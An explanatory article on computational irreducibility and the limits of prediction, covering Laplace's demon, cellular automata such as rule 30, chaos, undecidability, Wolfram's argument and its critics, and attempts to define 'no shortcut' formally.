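# Computational irreducibility in physical systems and the limits of long-term prediction

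## What makes a deterministic system predictable?

A system is computationally irreducible if no calculation reaches its future state in substantially fewer steps than the system itself takes. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who coined the term, suggested in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) that most physical systems of any complexity may be irreducible. Irreducibility limits prediction even in deterministic systems, where the present state and the laws fix every later state. Determinism and predictability are distinct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats them as logically unconnected for human beings and other finite predictors. Prediction depends not only on what the laws fix but also on what someone inside the world can find out and calculate.

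### Laplace's demon

The classic picture of perfect prediction comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces of nature and the situation of every body at one instant, and is vast enough to analyse these data. For this intelligence, later called Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace did not think humans could come anywhere near it. He held that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference between them is our ignorance, which is why we need a theory of probability. Neil Lawrence stresses this point in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) and divides what the demon needs into laws, data and computation.

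Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) make the same division precise in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*. Their demon knows the true law by which the system changes, knows the system's exact starting state, and can calculate the state at any later time, from any starting state, as fast as he likes.

Predicting a deterministic system takes calculation, although in the most famous successes of astronomy this looks like a formality. In the 1750s, Alexis Clairaut set out to predict the return of Halley's comet. He had Newton's law of gravitation and good observations of the comet's earlier visits, but Jupiter and Saturn disturb its orbit, and allowing for them took what Laplace calls "immense calculations". The result put the comet's closest approach to the Sun in April 1759, and the actual approach was in March.

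### Formulas and simulation

A state is a description of the system at one moment, complete enough for the law to determine what follows. If time advances in steps, the law is an update rule U that turns each state into the next: x(t+1) = U(x(t)). Simulation means applying U t times to get from the starting state x(0) to x(t). A shortcut is a procedure that gives x(t) with substantially less computation than simulation.

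Uniform circular motion has a shortcut, since one multiplication gives the position at any time. Suppose a bead moves around a ring at 0.3 turns per second, starting from a marked point. After t seconds it has made 0.3 × t turns, and the fractional part of that number is its position. After one second it is 0.3 of a turn from the mark. After 10,000,001 seconds it has made 3,000,000.3 turns, so it is again 0.3 of a turn from the mark. Adding 0.3 for each second would give the same answer but take about ten million additions. The multiplication takes only slightly more work for the later time, because the number has a few more digits.

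Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), regards most of the great triumphs of theoretical science as discoveries of formulas that made it unnecessary to trace a system's steps. Many other systems have no known formula of this kind, so we have to step them forward to find out what they do. The absence of a formula proves little by itself, since it may only mean that nobody has been clever enough to find one yet.

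### A cellular automaton by hand

The standard examples in this field are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update at each step by one fixed rule. A cell's new value depends only on its own current value and those of its neighbours. In the simplest family, the elementary rules, the cells form a single row, each cell holds 0 or 1, and only the nearest neighbour on each side counts. A cell and its two neighbours can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules. The eight new values, read as a binary number, give the rule its number from 0 to 255. MathWorld's *Elementary Cellular Automaton* lists all 256 rules.

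Rule 30 is the most studied of them. In binary, 30 is 00011110, which gives this table:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a single 1 in an endless row of 0s. Each cell's next value depends on the three-cell pattern centered on it. The cell to the left of the 1 has the pattern 001 and becomes 1, the middle cell has 010 and stays 1, and the cell to its right has 100 and becomes 1, so the next row is 111. The middle cell now has the pattern 111 and becomes 0 in the row after that. Repeating this process gives the rows below, which match those in MathWorld's *Rule 30*.

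```
step 0    0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
step 1    0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
step 2    0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
step 3    0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
step 4    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step, so row t is 2t + 1 cells wide, and working out every row up to the millionth takes about a trillion applications of the table. Some other rules take far less work to predict. Under rule 250, a cell becomes 1 if either neighbour is 1, and a single 1 grows into a checkerboard. A cell in the millionth row is 1 if it lies within a million places of the centre and its distance from the centre is an even number. Otherwise, it is 0. This shortcut is as good as the bead's. The first rows of rule 30 show no sign of a similar shortcut, although its table is no more complicated.

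### Turing machines and running time

Claiming that no procedure could do better than simulation requires a general definition of a procedure. The usual one is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It consists of an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state for each combination of state and scanned symbol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a small example with two states. The machine writes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, moving right and switching states each time, so from a blank tape it produces 0101… forever. Machines with larger tables can add, multiply or search for primes. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute whatever any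 step-by-step method can compute.

A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine. It has a single fixed table, takes as input a coded copy of the other machine's table together with that machine's input, and reproduces the other machine's run step by step. An ordinary computer works on the same principle, so it can run new software without new circuits. Other systems, including some cellular automata, are also universal, meaning that they can imitate any Turing machine given a suitable starting state.

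Calling something computable allows for any finite amount of time and tape, even more tape than the atoms in the universe could supply. For a finer measure, computer scientists use running time, the number of steps an algorithm needs as a function of the length n of its input, usually in the worst case. How fast this number grows matters most. For an input of 50 digits, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 2,500 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a quadrillion.

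Predicting the state of a cellular automaton after t steps, starting from a single 1, requires specifying t, which, as Wolfram notes, has only about log₂ t binary digits. A million, for example, has twenty. Each extra digit doubles the number of steps to simulate, so the work of plain simulation grows exponentially with the number of digits in t. The test for rule 250 needs only a quick check of the digits of t and of the cell's position, so it saves far more than a constant factor, such as the factor of two gained from a computer twice as fast.

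### Chaos and the pinball

The starting state of a physical system is never known exactly, and this matters much more in some systems than in others. For the bead on its ring, an error of a millimetre in the starting position stays a millimetre forever. An error in the speed makes the prediction worse in proportion to time, so an error of one part in a million puts the prediction off by a full turn after a million turns.

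In a chaotic deterministic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Two states that begin a small distance d apart are about d × e^(λt) apart after a time t, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate of divergence, and a positive λ means exponential growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) adds that such growth alone is not enough to define chaos satisfactorily. Repeatedly multiplying a number by 1.1 also drives neighbouring values apart exponentially, but it is not chaotic. Chaotic motion typically stretches small regions of states and folds them back, so that it stays within bounds without repeating itself.

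Heninger (2023) analyzes a simplified pinball table on which a ball bounces without friction among three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, arranged in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. Suppose two possible paths of the ball are parallel and a tiny distance db apart as they approach a disk. They hit it at slightly different places, where the directions the surface faces differ by a small angle dθ. From the geometry of a circle, db = R cos θ dθ, so dθ is at least db/R. Reflection doubles the difference in angle, so by the next disk the paths are at least 2L dθ apart, which is at least 2L/R = 5 times their original separation.

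After N bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of at least 5ᴺ, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. In twelve bounces, an error the width of an atom, roughly 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million, to about 2.4 cm or more. This is larger than the radius of the disk, so a ball predicted to hit the next disk squarely may miss it altogether.

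Better measurement extends the prediction only a little. The table shows how many bounces it takes for the uncertainty to exceed 2 cm if it grows exactly fivefold with each bounce.

| Uncertainty at the start | Bounces until it exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| 0.1 nanometre (an atom) | 12 |

Increasing the precision by a factor of ten million, from the top row to the bottom, makes ten more bounces predictable, because the number of predictable bounces grows with the logarithm of the precision.

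Heninger treats an atom's width as the finest precision that quantum mechanics permits, and concludes that no intelligence could predict more than twelve bounces, even in principle. That seems too strict. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely position and velocity can both be defined, but the limit is much looser for a heavy object than for an electron. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, the best compromise between the two leaves an initial uncertainty of around 10⁻¹⁷ m. No laboratory could prepare a pinball that precisely, because heat shakes every atom in the ball and the disks. Even if one could, the uncertainty would grow fivefold with each bounce, and prediction would fail by about the twenty-second.

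Some useful forecasts are still possible in a chaotic system. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, describes one kind of unpredictability as the spreading of a bundle of possible starting states beyond the desired accuracy. A forecaster with the right law can follow the whole bundle and state how probable each outcome is. This approach fails if the law is slightly wrong. In a hypothetical case of fish breeding in a pond, Frigg and colleagues compared the true law for the population with a model whose one-week error never exceeded 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran 1,024 possible starting values through both. The two sets of forecasts still overlapped fairly well after four weeks, but hardly at all after eight.

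### Three obstacles to prediction

Debates about irreducibility mostly set errors in the law aside and assume that the predictor knows it perfectly. Three separate obstacles remain even then.

Chaos limits prediction when the starting state is not known exactly. The pinball's path is simple geometry, and anyone with the exact starting position could work out each bounce with a straightedge and compass. A chaotic system can even have an excellent shortcut for computing its later states. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole-number part. This system is chaotic because errors double at every step. But if the starting number is exactly a fraction p/q, the state after t steps is r/q, where r is the remainder when 2ᵗ × p is divided by q. Repeated squaring gives the millionth state in about twenty squarings and a handful of doublings.

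Irreducibility concerns the amount of computation a prediction requires. Rule 30 started from a single 1 involves no measurement or rounding, but if it is irreducible, finding the millionth row still takes about as much computation as running the rule to that row. According to Wolfram, chaos theory showed that prediction needs the complete initial conditions as well as the rules, while irreducibility would make prediction laborious even for someone who had both. The limit is on the number of steps, so a computer that runs them faster than nature does can still give the answer early.

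Undecidability is more severe and arises with a different sort of question. A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. Turing proved this of the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops on a given input. Running a program for a million steps settles whether it stops by then, but if it is still going, it might stop at the next step or never.

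Physical systems can raise the same difficulty. Moore's *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990) showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions can be equivalent to a Turing machine, and that nearly any question about its long-term motion is then undecidable, even if the initial conditions are known exactly. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* points out that a weather forecaster could at least wish for better data and a bigger computer, but neither would make these questions decidable. Even a demon who could calculate the particle's position at any chosen time would have infinitely many times to check before concluding that it never reaches a given place.

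## What did Wolfram claim, and how does his argument run?

In a 1985 paper, Wolfram argued that if a physical system can itself work as a computer, no computer can in general predict what it will do faster than the system does it. He also conjectured that systems this hard to predict are common in nature. In *A New Kind of Science*, he offered the Principle of Computational Equivalence as a general reason to believe the conjecture. The 1985 argument is largely sound, although it proves less than his wording suggests. Critics have mostly attacked the Principle and the evidence for it.

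### How the idea arose

Scientists had long known that some equations are hard to solve. Wolfram Science's *History of computational irreducibility*, a note on the website of the 2002 book, goes back to Newton, who wrote in 1684 that finding exact, easily calculated laws for planets that all pull on one another "exceeds, if I am not mistaken, the force of any human mind". Around 1890, mathematicians showed that ordinary algebraic functions and integrals cannot solve the general problem of three gravitating bodies. In the 1950s and 1960s, people often discussed whether a computer could simulate the weather faster than it happened. According to Wolfram, nearly everyone blamed such difficulties on crude models, poor measurements or a lack of ingenuity. Logicians had discovered undecidable problems in the 1930s, but Wolfram recalls that scientists regarded them as an abstract curiosity.

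Wolfram began studying cellular automata in 1981, hoping to explain how complicated patterns arise in nature. He recounts in Wolfram Science's *My work on cellular automata* that he long assumed a simple starting row would give simple behaviour. When his pictures looked random, he attributed the randomness to the random rows he had started from. In June 1984 he took printouts of rule 30 and rule 110 on a flight to London, and within days he was giving talks about the randomness in rule 30. About a month later, he first described computational irreducibility while writing an article on software for *Scientific American*. The 1985 paper came early in the study of undecidability in physics. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) dates most of the first results to the 1980s and early 1990s.

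### Why nothing can outrun a universal system

Wolfram's argument begins by relating physical systems to computers. A physical theory describes a system's behavior as a computation that turns initial data into later states, and a computer is itself a physical system that obeys the same laws. Treating every physical process as a computation is a widely shared assumption. Sutner (2009), in *Computational Processes and Incompleteness*, says it is not particularly controversial, but adds that counting a waterfall as a computation requires a somewhat relaxed view of what computation is.

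According to Wolfram, a shortcut is possible when the predictor can perform more sophisticated computations than the system can. For example, a computer can predict rule 250's checkerboard without running every step, because it can do arithmetic on the step number t. The predictor has no such advantage over a universal system, which can run any program the predictor can. Wolfram makes the same point about self-prediction, arguing that a computer can find the outcome of its own run only by carrying it out.

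The paper does not prove this, but the standard proof is short. Suppose a program P could report, in far fewer than t steps, whether any given program will show 0 or 1 at step t. A program D could then run P on D itself and show the opposite of P's answer. Because P is fast, D finishes before step t, and its output contradicts the prediction. So P cannot exist. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a precise version in 1965, so this step of the argument is a theorem.

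The theorem rules out a predictor that is fast for every program and every input. So a universal system that runs programs efficiently has some starting states whose evolution is hard to predict, but these may be rare. A laptop, for example, can run any program that fits in its memory, but when it is running a clock, anyone can predict what it will show at noon tomorrow. Wolfram writes that the evolution of a universal cellular automaton must be irreducible. This is true of the automaton across all its starting states as a whole, but any particular run may still be reducible.

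He also has to exclude physical devices more powerful than any universal computer, since such a device might predict a system's behavior faster than the system evolves. He expects that there are none, and says this holds if information has a finite density in every physical system and travels at a finite rate through a space of finitely many dimensions. Under those conditions, a limited region has finitely many distinguishable states, and only its immediate surroundings can affect it in a short time, so a computer can simulate it piece by piece. This is an assumption about nature that the textbook equations of classical mechanics do not satisfy, because they give a particle's position as a real number with infinitely many digits.

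Wolfram also assumes that all universal computers anyone could build need the same time for large problems, to within a polynomial factor. Quantum computers challenge this assumption, since in theory they factor large numbers exponentially faster than any known method for ordinary computers. Aaronson (2002), in *Book Review on A New Kind of Science*, quotes Wolfram's answer that such speedups probably reflect idealisations in the current models of physics, but found him vague about which idealisations he meant. Even a working quantum computer could not answer the undecidable questions, because an ordinary computer can simulate it given enough time.

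### The cost of computing a late state

Wolfram's first example is finding the value of a single cell after t steps, starting from a given finite row. For a simple rule such as 250, finding the answer takes about as long as reading the question, because t has only about log t digits. Simulation takes time of order t, or more on a computer that updates the cells one at a time.

A machine that simulates a billion steps per second needs about 13 days to reach step t if t has 50 binary digits, and about 40 trillion years if t has 100. The work for the simple rule only doubles between the two cases.

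Wolfram argues that no method can always predict a cell's value at step t of a universal automaton in time polynomial in log t. A universal automaton can carry out any computation of length t in a number of steps at most polynomial in t. Such a method would therefore let every computation of length t be done in time polynomial in log t, which the theorem rules out. The argument does not rule out smaller savings, such as a method that takes √t steps and so reaches step one trillion in a million steps. In 2002 Wolfram made a stronger claim, that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself takes. The 1985 argument does not establish this, and whether a √t method would count as a shortcut depends on how one defines irreducibility.

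Random starting rows complicate the comparison. Under many rules, the value of a cell after t steps depends on a stretch of starting cells whose length grows in proportion to t. Just reading those cells takes time of order t, even if the rule has a simple formula. This growing dependence is the cellular automaton's version of chaos, and Wolfram equates its growth rate with the Lyapunov exponent. Starting from a single 1 avoids this difficulty and is therefore a cleaner test.

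### Questions about all time

The paper then turns to questions about unlimited time, such as whether the pattern that grows from a given row will eventually die out or grow forever. For universal automata this question is undecidable, because a general method for answering it could also be used to solve the halting problem.

Wolfram tends to present undecidability as what irreducibility becomes when time is unlimited, but irreducibility alone does not make a long-run question undecidable. Under rule 30, every finite pattern grows to the left at each step, because 001 gives a 1. It is therefore easy to tell that no pattern ever dies out, however hard its interior may be to compute. To prove a question undecidable, one must translate a known undecidable problem into it or find another direct proof.

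A finite automaton with N cells and k possible values per cell has only kᴺ states, so it must repeat itself within kᴺ steps, and simulation can always determine its long-term behavior. The simulation may still take too long to be practical, since 300 cells with two values have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. Wolfram notes that predicting the long-term behavior of universal automata confined to a finite number of cells is PSPACE-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time, and computer scientists widely conjecture that such problems have no fast solution.

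Much of the paper consists of physical questions to which Wolfram thought these limits might apply.

| Question | Status in the 1985 paper |
|---|---|
| Will a solution of a differential equation ever enter a certain region? | May be undecidable |
| Is a certain system of n bodies ultimately stable? | May be undecidable |
| Does a system have an attractor (a set of states it settles towards) whose dimension exceeds some value? | May be undecidable |
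| Does a generalised Ising model, a lattice model of a magnet, have a phase transition? | May be undecidable for an infinite lattice |
| Do two finite descriptions give the same solution of Einstein's equations? | Undecidable |
| Which shape of a polymer has the lowest energy? | NP-complete |
| Does a spin glass, a disordered magnet, have a state below a given energy? | NP-complete |

A long enough search will always find an answer to the two NP-complete problems. NP problems are those whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest among them. Wolfram concludes that if only a lengthy computation can find a system's state of lowest energy, then the physical process that leads the system there must also take a long time.

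The entries marked "may be" are conjectures, which the paper supports by analogy with cellular automata. In 2002 Wolfram added the questions of whether a body in a scattering process will ever escape to infinity and, for formal models in biology, whether an organism will ever stop growing. Moore's 1990 proof confirmed that questions about the motion of a single particle can be undecidable. But he designed the forces on the particle for this purpose, so the proof does not settle whether the stability of bodies that attract one another by gravity is undecidable.

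### Are such systems common?

By 1985 researchers had shown how to build universal computers out of electric circuits, gases of hard spheres with obstacles, and networks of chemical reactions. Wolfram conceded that these constructions were "arcane" and that hard problems would be rare if they occurred only there. His paper's stated thesis is that hard problems are "in fact common".

He supported the claim partly by pointing out that physicists study many systems only by explicit simulation or exhaustive search, and know few shortcuts. He also drew on cellular automata, which he had sorted into four classes in 1983 by how they behave from random starting rows. Class 1 automata become uniform, and class 2 automata settle into fixed or repeating patterns. Class 3 automata, such as rule 30, go on looking random, while class 4 automata, such as rule 110, produce localised structures that move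 and collide. Wolfram strongly suspected that class 4 automata are generally universal. He thought class 3 automata might not be, but still expected most of them to be irreducible, because a system can be unable to perform some computations and still have no shortcut for those it does perform. The paper's figure shows seven patterns, four of which the caption describes as "probably" irreducible.

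### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

According to Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, nearly every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple amounts to a computation, and all these computations are equally sophisticated. He holds that they reach essentially one highest level, that of universal systems. He stresses that this is surprising, since one might expect natural processes to range over many levels of sophistication.

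The Principle is also a stronger claim than universality. Wolfram points out that a proof of universality shows only that some starting state will make a rule perform a sophisticated computation. He asserts that even typical simple starting states will almost always lead to equally sophisticated behaviour, unless the behaviour looks obviously simple. Nobody has proved this for rule 30 started from a single 1, but Wolfram writes that he "strongly suspects" that essentially every possible computation occurs somewhere in its pattern.

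Wolfram describes the Principle as part law of nature, part abstract fact and part definition. This makes it awkward to assess, because experiments can test a law of nature, only a proof can establish an abstract fact, and a definition needs neither.

Wolfram argues for irreducibility by comparing the predictor with the system. Under his Principle of Computational Equivalence, brains and mathematical methods are no more sophisticated than the system they are predicting, even if its rules are simple, so the predictor has no advantage to exploit. But equal sophistication, in the sense of universality, means only that each system can imitate the other, perhaps very slowly. If a universal system needed 2ⁿ steps to do what a laptop does in n steps, the laptop could easily outrun it on that task.

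This gap mattered for rule 110, which Matthew Cook proved universal while working for Wolfram. Aaronson pointed out in 2002 that Cook's proof relied on simulations of Turing machines that were only known to work with an exponential slowdown. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that rule 110 can imitate a Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown. But the imitated machine still has to be encoded into the starting row in an extremely complicated way, as Aaronson had also pointed out. He asked whether any extremely short program solves a useful problem, such as multiplying matrices, with the input in its standard form, and noted that Wolfram had given no example.

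### Undecidable problems easier than halting

The Principle allows nothing between the obviously simple and the universal. But some undecidable problems are strictly easier than the halting problem. One problem is no harder than another if a program could solve it when given answers to the other. Halting is the hardest of the problems for which a program can confirm every "yes" by running long enough, even if it can never confirm some of the "no" answers. In 1944 Emil Post asked whether any of the others are undecidable but easier than halting, and in the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently showed that some are. Logicians call such problems intermediate.

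Sutner describes a simplified version of their construction, in which an algorithm builds two growing lists of numbers, S and A. S must be undecidable but too weak to help any program decide which numbers are in A. For each program that might decide A using S, the algorithm picks a number w, leaves it out of A, and keeps running the program on w. If the program ever outputs that w is not in A, the algorithm adds w to A and freezes the part of S that the program used, so the program stays wrong about w.

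To make S undecidable, the algorithm must also put into S at least one number from every infinite list that a program can produce. If S were decidable, the numbers missing from it would form such a list, and S would contain none of them. Adding numbers to S can disturb what the algorithm has frozen, so the algorithm ranks its tasks by priority. Only the finitely many tasks ranked above a given one can undo it, and the algorithm eventually completes every task for good. S is easier than the halting problem because A can be decided using the halting problem but not using S.

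This result doesn't undermine the 1985 argument, which infers undecidability from universality and never the reverse. The Principle is more vulnerable to it. Wolfram responds in *Intermediate degrees*, on Wolfram Science, that the result depends on looking only at what one chooses to call the output. The algorithm that builds S has to run every possible program, so it contains universal components.

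Sutner showed that this defense has substance. The lists S and A together are enough to solve the halting problem, so someone who watches the whole construction sees a process as hard as that problem. To make this precise, he defined a computational process as a very simple machine that repeatedly rewrites a row of symbols, with an observer who may read each row using only a fixed amount of memory. A process counts as intermediate if some observer can extract an undecidable set from it but none can extract one as hard as the halting problem. He proved that the simplified Friedberg–Muchnik construction does not yield an intermediate process, and he conjectures that all constructions of this type also fail to do so.

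The verdict depends on how much computing power the definition allows the observer. An observer with much more power could ignore the process and run its own computation, so even a machine that only writes longer and longer rows of zeros would count as fully difficult. The objection stands if one considers questions instead of processes. Sutner had earlier proved that for every level of difficulty up to that of the halting problem, there is a one-dimensional cellular automaton for which the question "does this row ever lead to that one?" is exactly that hard.

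All known intermediate problems are artificial. Sutner quotes the logician Martin Davis, who observed in 2003 that nobody had found one among the problems people had already studied and named. Since the Principle covers only "almost all" processes, a few contrived exceptions cannot refute it.

Moore thinks natural exceptions may exist. In a lecture for Complexity Explorer, an online teaching site, he discusses the standard map, a chaotic system that repeatedly moves the points of a plane. He doubts that any shortcut predicts the fate of a point, but he also sees no way to build a computer out of such a messy system. The map might therefore have undecidable long-run behaviour without being universal. Moore adds that nobody could then prove the behaviour undecidable, because the proof would have to rely on the halting problem. That is too pessimistic, since Friedberg and Muchnik proved undecidability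 for problems to which halting does not reduce. But their method works on problems built for the purpose, and nobody knows how to apply it to a given physical system.

### How good is the evidence?

Wolfram's main evidence for the Principle is a large survey of simple programs, presented in about a thousand pictures. In the lecture slides *Cellular Automata, Decidability and Phasespace*, Sutner (2009) calls the collection of simulations very impressive but notes that all the systems in it are small and that nobody can search the larger ones systematically. As Wolfram himself writes, it is in general undecidable whether a given system is universal, so universality has to be proved case by case, and for most of the complicated patterns in the book there is no such proof.

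A pattern that looks complicated may still have a shortcut. In *A Rare Blend of Monster Raving Egomania and Utter Batshit Insanity*, Shalizi complains that Wolfram gives no quantitative measure of complexity and in effect calls a pattern complex if it is visually interesting and passes standard tests for randomness. Shalizi also denies that rule 110's universality makes it as complex as anything in the universe. He discloses that lawyers for Wolfram's company once threatened to sue him and his co-authors, so he is not a neutral critic, but his criticism does not depend on his motives.

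Wolfram replies that models based on simple programs capture what natural systems can compute, while traditional models often reduce a system to a few numbers linked by a formula and so make it look simple. That explains why physicists might have overlooked irreducibility. It also means that the evidence depends on how well simple programs match nature, and Kadanoff (2002), in *A New Kind of Science?*, found no comparison with experiment in Wolfram's book.

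Wolfram suspected that, even for quite simple automata, deciding whether some starting row leads to a given result is NP-complete. Aaronson gave a mathematical reason to doubt that typical cases are this hard. He considered rule 110 on a row of n cells, and asked whether a given final row can arise after t steps from a starting row that meets some easily checked condition. There are 2ⁿ starting rows and 2ⁿ possible final rows, so a final row has on average exactly one starting row that leads to it. For most final rows the list of candidates therefore stays short, and a computer can find them by working backwards and check each one. The hardest cases may be as hard as Wolfram suspected, but a fast algorithm handles all except a small fraction.

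### What was new?

Kadanoff, a physicist, credited Edward Fredkin of MIT with the idea that the universe is a kind of cellular automaton. He described the Principle as an extension of Wolfram's four classes, a scheme that had so far proved "neither subtle nor fruitful". Shalizi traced the observation that simple rules produce complex results back to Turing, Kolmogorov and Post. To Aaronson, the Principle seemed to express conventional wisdom in theoretical computer science, a complaint about its novelty rather than its truth. Franklin, a mathematician writing for other mathematicians, was more favorable in *Book review*, judging what the book says to be true apart from some of the more speculative parts.

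Complaints that Wolfram was not first mostly concern the ideas that simple rules can produce complexity and that the universe is a computer. Irreducibility is the narrower claim that, for many such rules, there is no faster way to find the outcome than to run the rule. The logical core of this claim was available from 1965, and Wolfram's contribution was to propose that irreducibility is common in physical systems.

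### Wolfram's recent statements

Wolfram now also says that nature can use irreducibility. In an interview reported in the newsletter Natural 20's *Stephen Wolfram told me the universe's source code*, he described biological evolution as "mining the computational universe for lumps of irreducibility". On this view, evolution comes across complicated processes that happen to do something useful and fits them together, rather than designing its solutions.

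Wolfram returned to the question of how to prove that a computation has no shortcut in a January 2026 essay, "P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation: A Ruliological Approach". Ruliology is his name for the study of what simple rules do. In his 2002 book, he had proposed to examine every Turing machine of a given small size and show that none solves a certain problem within a certain time. Aaronson doubted that this would work even for machines with five states and two symbols, because nobody then knew how long such a machine can run on a blank tape before it halts. The longest run anyone had found was 47,176,870 steps, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that no halting machine of that size runs longer.

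## How can "no shortcut" be defined exactly?

Wolfram did not formally define irreducibility when he first proposed it. The most thorough attempt at a definition is *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), by the physicist Hervé Zwirn and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye. They tried and rejected several definitions before settling on one, which Zwirn later had to revise.

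### Why the plain wording fails

A definition of irreducibility has to compare simulation with a single program that gives the system's correct state after n steps for every n. If n is fixed, some program can almost always produce the state with much less work than simulation, because the answer can be stored in it. For example, someone could run rule 30 for a million steps once and store the final row in a program that prints it. Printing the row's two million cells takes about two million operations, while simulation takes about a trillion. This method can't work for every n, because a finite program can't store infinitely many rows.

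Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) raise the concern, in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, that ordinary running time is a function of input length, so it is undefined for a single run from a fixed starting state, the case that interested Wolfram. Zwirn and Delahaye's approach avoids this problem by fixing the starting state and treating the step number n as the input. The system then becomes a function f, where f(n) is the state after n steps.

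Running time also depends on the machine. To check whether a word of n letters reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with one tape needs on the order of n² steps, because its head has to keep travelling between the two ends. A two-tape machine needs only on the order of n steps, because it can copy the word and compare the two copies. Similarly, if a one-tape machine writes out the rows of an elementary cellular automaton one after another, its head has to travel back and forth for each cell, and n rows take on the order of n³ steps. A two-tape machine can read the old row from one tape and write the new row on the other, which takes only about n² steps.

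Another difficulty is that a program can reach state n without computing the earlier states and still not take a shortcut. For example, it could simulate rule 30 with every 0 and 1 swapped, and swap them back at the end, without ever producing any of the true earlier rows. Irreducibility therefore can't be defined as the need to compute all the earlier states. Defining it as the lack of a formula for state n is no better, because "formula" has no precise meaning until one says which operations it may contain, as Zwirn (2023) points out in *Explaining Emergence*.

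### Known limits on faster programs

Three theorems about Turing machines constrain any definition. By the linear speed-up theorem, if a machine takes T(n) steps on inputs of length n, then for any ε > 0 another machine does the same job in εT(n) + n steps. The faster machine packs many tape symbols into one symbol of a larger alphabet, so each of its steps does the work of many old ones. Almost every slow computation can be made a thousand times faster this way, so a shortcut has to save more than a constant factor.

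The speedup from extra tapes is also limited. A one-tape machine can simulate T(n) steps of a many-tape machine in on the order of T(n)² steps. Extra tapes can therefore reduce n² steps to n, as in the word-checking example, but never 2ⁿ to n². A definition that distinguishes n² from n still has to specify the kind of machine, and Zwirn later settled on machines with at least two tapes.

The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some computations are slow. If g(n) grows faster than log n, some problems can be solved in T(n) × g(n) steps but not in any constant multiple of T(n). For example, some problem takes more than order n² steps but no more than order n²(log n)². Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that no one can speed up a universal machine by much more than a factor of (log n)². An efficient universal machine is only about a factor of log n slower than the machines it simulates,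 so making it much faster on every input would let it solve some of these problems in less time than the theorem allows. The theorem is a sharper form of the 1965 result behind Wolfram's argument. Neither shows that any particular run is slow.

Some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, from the 1960s, shows that for certain problems, every program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. Wolfram mentions such endlessly reducible computations in *Speed-up theorems*, a note to his 2002 book. Blum constructed his problems to have this property, but they show that we cannot assume there is a fastest program to compare with the system.

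### Measuring the state instead of the work

Zwirn and Delahaye first considered measuring how complicated the successive states are. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A thousand repetitions of 01 have low complexity because a short program can print them. Most strings have no such regularity, and the shortest program for each is roughly as long as the string. Changing the universal machine that runs the programs alters the complexity by at most a constant.

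A first candidate definition required the complexity of row n to exceed that of the number n by a fixed amount, so that each row would record how long the automaton had been running. This condition does not rule out shortcuts. An automaton that starts from a single 1 and adds a 1 at each end at every step keeps such a record, since counting the 1s gives n, yet anyone can write down its millionth row without simulation.

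Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong measure of whether a rule has a shortcut, because it ignores running time. A program that contains the table for rule 30 and the number one million completely describes the millionth row. The number takes twenty binary digits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, however long the program takes to run. So the complexity of row n never exceeds that of n by more than a constant, whether or not the rule has a shortcut.

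The same problem undermines a more recent definition. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) defines a process as irreducible if, for almost all inputs, the shortest program that turns the input into the output is at least as long as the process's running time, minus a constant. But the process's own program already turns every input into its output, and that program's length is fixed. The inequality can therefore hold only if the running time stays below some fixed bound for almost all inputs, so the definition excludes every process that takes longer and longer to run.

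Charles Bennett's logical depth does take time into account. It is roughly the time a universal machine needs to produce a string from its shortest program. A random string is shallow because its shortest program just prints it, and a long row of zeros is shallow too. Deep strings have regularities that only a long computation can exploit. Zwirn and Delahaye considered requiring each row to be deeper than the last. Because an irreducible automaton might occasionally produce a shallow row, they relaxed this to require only that the depth keep returning to the order of n², the number of cell updates in a full simulation.

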